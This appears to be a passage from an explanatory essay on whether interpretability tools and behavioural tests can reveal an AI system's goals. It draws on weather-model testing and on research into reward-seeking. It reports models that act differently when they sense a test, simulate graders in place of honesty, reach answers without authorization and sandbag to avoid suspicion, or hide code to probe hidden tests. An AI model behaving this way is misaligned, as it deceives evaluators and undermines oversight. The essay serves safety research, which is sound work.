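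In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) more cleanly separated what a model represents from what influences its decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model sees ten facts about a situation and decides whether to break a safety policy, but its rule uses at most four of them. An agent sees ten of the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool for inspecting the model's internals, and has to predict the model's other decisions.

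When the models' explanations of their rules were accurate, reading them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the models' internals. When the explanations were missing or false, gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input and what their values were. Gradients came closer to showing which facts the decision depended on. A model has to represent all ten facts to process the question, so finding one of them inside the model is weak evidence that its rule uses that fact.

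Planted behaviours may give misleading results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method and found that the originals had lost some of their general abilities. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activity into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. It recovered the hidden rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore be due to damage to the models.

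*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to ordinary use. It studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked an agent to predict which edits of this kind would change a model's behaviour, with and without tools that read the model's internals.

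None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. The tools were sparse autoencoders, models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, and a tool that describes activity in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language tool's output included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

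The agents could read the models' internals but not alter them, since an alteration could have revealed the answer. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) did alter model internals. It planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. Suppressing the features associated with an objective cut its measured expression from 1.0 to 0.0. This is strong evidence that the features affected what the models wrote, but it doesn't show whether a model was trying to promote the brand or merely had a habit of mentioning it.

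### From a represented concept to a goal

| Method | Strongest claim it supports by itself |
|---|---|
| Matching a feature to labelled cases, such as cyclones or exploited biases | The network represents something that varies with the concept |
| Describing internal activity in words | The network represents the concept |
| Comparing representations between networks | The networks draw similar distinctions |
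| Gradients | An input or feature affects the output, for small changes |
| Suppressing or amplifying a feature, with controls that disturb the network equally | The feature affects behaviour |
| Watching behaviour in situations left out of training | The system pursues one goal rather than another, if the two would lead to different actions there |

None of the internal methods can establish the third claim on its own, because pursuing a goal means choosing whichever actions lead to it, and those actions differ between situations. A feature that makes an agent run right whenever it is active affects behaviour, but it could just as easily be part of a habit as part of a goal.

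Combining an internal change with a behavioural test would give better evidence of what the agent is pursuing. Suppose researchers find a feature in the coin-game agent that represents where the coin is, and alter it to indicate a ledge on the left. If the agent turns round, climbs to the ledge by a route it has never taken, and does the same for other false positions, it is probably pursuing the coin. If it keeps running right, it is not pursuing the coin, provided that the alteration worked. The researchers could check this by training a simple readout to predict the coin's position from other parts of the network, and seeing whether the predicted position also shifts to the ledge.

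## How testing goals differs from testing weather models

Giving a coin-game agent a false position for the coin would be a fair test, because its designers know which goal they intended and the agent can't tell a test from an ordinary level. A language model that writes code for a company is harder to test because its developers can't fully specify what they want from it, and it may recognize when it is being tested.

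The case for borrowing the weather tests depends on four premises:

1. An independent reference fixes the right answer.
2. The system does not react to being tested.
3. The test measures one stable property.
4. Fuller training data favour the mechanism.

Premises 1 to 3 concern whether a test result means what it seems to mean. Premise 4 concerns the remedy, since it implies that richer training would correct the problems the tests uncover.

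### Premise 1: an independent reference fixes the right answer

Physics determines how much dry air a forecast should contain and which way the wind should turn around a new low. This standard is incomplete, since nobody knows exactly how the atmosphere would respond to oceans 4 K warmer, but it doesn't depend on what the developers wanted. An agent's intended goal does depend on what its developers wanted, and they convey it through instructions, examples and scores that cover only some of the situations the agent will meet.

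*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of correct scores can guarantee that a system has learned the intended goal. The system in the paper answers questions, and its intended goal is honesty, which means giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The difficulty comes from latent variables, which are facts that the developers can't observe. In one example, an AI reads weather reports with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but no instrument recorded the sunshine, so no score can depend directly on it.

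In another example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If Y stands for whether the code is correct, two rules could fit those labels:

honesty: give the answer y with the highest Pr(Y = y | what the system observes)

simulating the evaluator: give the answer y with the highest Pr(Y = y | what the engineer observes)

Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 programs, all correctly, so both rules score 100%. The system then receives 100 programs with well-hidden faults, and the engineer would notice the faults in 20 of them. A capable honest system reports all 100 as faulty, while a simulator reports 20. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator if it does not favour any one of the systems with the best possible score. If the engineer had instead mislabelled 50 of the 10,000 programs in a way that the system could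 learn to predict, honesty would score 99.5% and simulation 100%, so every system with the best possible score would be a simulator.

The proof does not establish how often this would happen in practice, where networks learn some solutions more readily than others. It also covers only feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out solving the problem with training methods that use a network's internals. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

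A tester doesn't need to define the whole goal, though, only to find narrow cases where people agree on the answer and the proxy would lead to a different one. For example, the tester could plant a fault that engineers usually miss in a working program. If a system can find such faults when asked to look for them, but calls this program correct because an engineer would, it isn't being honest. The weather tests are narrow too, and the wind-adjustment experiment on Pangu-Weather was still informative.

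Sometimes an answer can be checked only later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from that position. Friedl and colleagues use this case to show how a latent variable can become observable. Testers can likewise ask a system questions that nobody can answer yet, but a system that expects someone to check later has a special reason to be accurate on those questions.

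Planted faults become less useful once developers train on them. The grader then judges code better, but it still misses other faults, and the theorem applies again to those.

Seeing a system take the right action also doesn't show why it took it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking (taking unintended actions that score well) from reward-seeking (working out what would score well and acting on it). A model might consider writing the expected test results into its code, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and refrain. That model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and it would pass a test that looked only for cheating. A simple game-playing agent can do the reverse by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without having any concept of a grader. The narrow cases must therefore be ones where the model expects the grader to reward the wrong answer.

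### Premise 2: the system does not react to being tested

A weather network receives the state of the atmosphere and has no information about why someone is running it. The average atmosphere that Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather was smoother than any real day, so the network might have responded to it oddly. But its training never rewarded it for passing tests, so there was no particular reason for an odd response to be the right one. Developers can train a weather model to produce a realistic spectrum, but it will then also produce that spectrum in daily use.

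A language model can often infer from its prompt that someone is evaluating it. This recognition is known as test awareness. If A is the system's action, and G and P are the actions that the intended goal and the proxy recommend, a test is a good guide to ordinary use only if

Pr(A | G, P, tested) = Pr(A | G, P, not tested)

The two sides are equal for a weather model because the network cannot tell the conditions apart, but they may well differ for a model that seeks approval.

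Højmark and colleagues, citing Needham and colleagues (2025) among others, think leading models are becoming more aware of their situation. They also measured a related kind of awareness, that of a grader. In their tests of reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader in writing in 30–32% of attempts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, the model targeted the grader without any written reasoning about it. These tasks were designed to bring out reward-seeking, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

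Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

Some models have gone further and cheated on the evaluation. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

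Test awareness is especially damaging when the test sets the grader's preferences against someone else's. Højmark and colleagues show three attempts in which a model treated this conflict as a test. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. In the third, GPT-5.5 decided it was being tested and submitted code in the style that users preferred. These attempts were picked as illustrations, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

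Suppose a model always seeks approval and recognizes the test in a fraction q of attempts. When it recognizes the test, it does what users want, because it expects the evaluator to reward that. Otherwise it does what the stated grader wants. If a behaviour is what the grader wants in one condition and what users want in the other, its rate is 1 − q in the first and q in the second, so

gap = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

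If q is 0.1, the gap is 80 percentage points. The gap falls to zero when q is 0.5, and above that the model appears to favour users. A tester who finds a gap of zero might conclude that producing what graders reward isn't one of the model's goals, when it is the only one.

One reply is to change the model's beliefs through training instead of putting the contrast in the prompt, as in the experiment on promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can hold such beliefs fairly deeply. Planted claims influenced models on indirectly related tasks, persisted under hostile questioning, and had internal representations close to those of real facts.

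The method has weaknesses. The planted beliefs often didn't come up during tasks, so the team dropped two parts of the usual recipe that stop a model from bringing up planted facts where they don't belong. Without those parts, a model can tell slightly more easily that a belief was planted. The team scanned all the attempts and found no clear case of a model doubting its beliefs, but the scan could catch only doubts that the model wrote down. The team also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favours one authority over another.

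Changing a model's beliefs doesn't remove test awareness altogether, and it shouldn't when the aim is to measure reward-seeking. A model that seeks a grader's approval may not show it if the task looks so much like ordinary use that the model thinks no grader is present. The task therefore has to look graded without revealing that it tests loyalty to the grader. If it looks too much like an evaluation of the model's character, the model may again do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants.

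A model's awareness of being graded can weaken alignment training as well as tests of its goals. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The training may have changed the model's beliefs about what graders reward in certain settings but not its underlying preference.

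### Premise 3: the test measures one stable property

A weather model's skill also varies. GraphCast's ten-day forecasts, for example, are much better at large scales than at small ones. Meteorologists therefore score forecasts separately for each region, height and scale, which they can do because they know the full list of regions in advance.

Reward-seeking also depends on the setting. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model might follow rough rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a stated set of tasks and limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They expected reward-seeking to be strongest there, because developers train heavily on coding and coding environments often make clear what a grader checks.

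The average result can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose that when the grader and the user disagree, a model sides with the grader in 80% of coding tasks and 5% of chats. A test split evenly between the two gives an average of 42.5%. If 90% of the model's real conversations are chats, the average in use is 12.5%. Neither average describes the model well, so a developer needs separate rates for coding tasks and chats.

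Reporting results by setting, as meteorologists do, partly answers this objection. There is also some evidence of a common tendency within coding, because the three style choices in the contrastive belief experiment tended to change together. That would be unlikely if each reflected only a quirk in how the model writes lists or quotation marks. But nobody has a complete list of an agent's possible situations, so testers can't know which ones they have missed.

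The most important missing situation may be one without a grader. In that situation, it matters whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect another goal. The table compares both kinds of model with one that follows its developers' intentions.

| What the model does | Grader rewards what developers intend | Grader rewards something else | Model believes no grader is present |
|---|---|---|---|
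| Follows developers' intentions | Intended action | Intended action | Intended action |
| Wants approval for its own sake | Intended action | What the grader rewards | Hard to predict |
| Wants approval to protect another goal | Intended action | What the grader rewards | Whatever serves the other goal |

The contrastive belief experiment covers the middle column of outcomes. It can identify a model that seeks approval, but not why it does so. A weather model has no equivalent of the last column, because the atmosphere follows the same laws whether or not anyone checks the forecast.

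Reward-seeking may also differ between models that had similar kinds of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried but failed to replicate the contrastive belief result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks. The post treats this as good news about Olmo, and it may be, but a model that failed to recall the planted beliefs could produce the same result. The finding is better evidence that such training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking than evidence about Olmo's goal.

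### Premise 4: fuller training data favour the mechanism

In the Lorenz 96 experiments, networks behaved more like the true equations when their training data included the small, fast variables, although their forecasts became less accurate. By analogy, an agent trained in more kinds of situations should come closer to the intended goal. This happened in the coin game when a few training levels had the coin in unusual places.

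Recent work on reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, gives reason to doubt the analogy. *Physics of RL*, a post presenting a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

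A trait can spread even if no grader rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In the simplest case, each attempt gains weight in proportion to its reward and keeps its traits, so that

change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where the trait counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. In simulations, the reward depended on the quality of an action and ignored the trait. Traits that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, and traits that tended to accompany bad ones became rarer.

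Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. After one round of training, the share of attempts that do this rises to about 1.2%. If the advantage lasted, the share would reach about 71% after 30 rounds.

The advantage may not last, because the model also gets better at doing the task without thinking about the grader. Training in more environments leaves less practice for tricks that work in only one. If developers run 10,000 attempts in a single environment, such a trick can get up to 10,000 attempts of practice. If they spread those attempts over 1,000 environments, it gets about 10. Skill at working out what a grader rewards can still improve over all 10,000 attempts if it carries over from one environment to another.

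*Physics of RL* expresses this idea in equations. Each attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and the model has a separate skill for each case, with the second called a local skill. Both skills can reach the same maximum, and each grows faster the more the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage that the local skill doesn't close in time, or if the model learns it much faster. Adding environments favours reward-seeking further, as long as it helps on average and its skill transfers at least as well as local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

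The post acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task doesn't help the model on attempts where it also reasons about the grader. Readers objected that reasoning about the grader may have drawbacks, and that if it relies on local skill anyway, the model might do better to develop that skill alone. They added that motives specific to one setting might make the best strategies there easier to find. The toy model shows how variety could favour reward-seeking, but measurements on real training runs would have to establish whether it does.

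The Lorenz 96 result and the hypothesis about RL can both be right, because richer training favours a model of whatever process produces the training signal, and that process differs between the two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues added variables that had been missing from the data. The true equations had generated every value, so the fuller data favoured the mechanism that the network should learn. More varied RL adds situations, but graders still generate every reward, so it favours a model of the grader. ERA5 falls in between, because a network that reproduced it perfectly would capture a great deal of real weather along with ERA5's artifacts.

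This also explains why variety helped in the coin game, where the reward followed the coin wherever the designers put it. But new environments don't penalize a model that correctly predicts each grader.

However, doing what the developers intend also works across environments. Variety may favour both strategies over tricks that work only in particular environments, without favouring either strategy over the other. Which of the two is favoured would then depend on how easily a model learns each and on the graders' mistakes.

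Suppose graders reward the wrong action in 2% of attempts, so a model that follows the developers' intentions scores 98% and a perfect reward-seeker scores 100%. If each round of training changes the odds in proportion to reward, it multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Starting from 1 to 100, the odds would be even after about 228 rounds. If graders made mistakes in 0.2% of attempts, it would take about 2,300 rounds, and with perfect graders the odds wouldn't change. Developers who add many environments with unreliable graders could therefore make reward-seeking more likely even while they train away simpler proxies.
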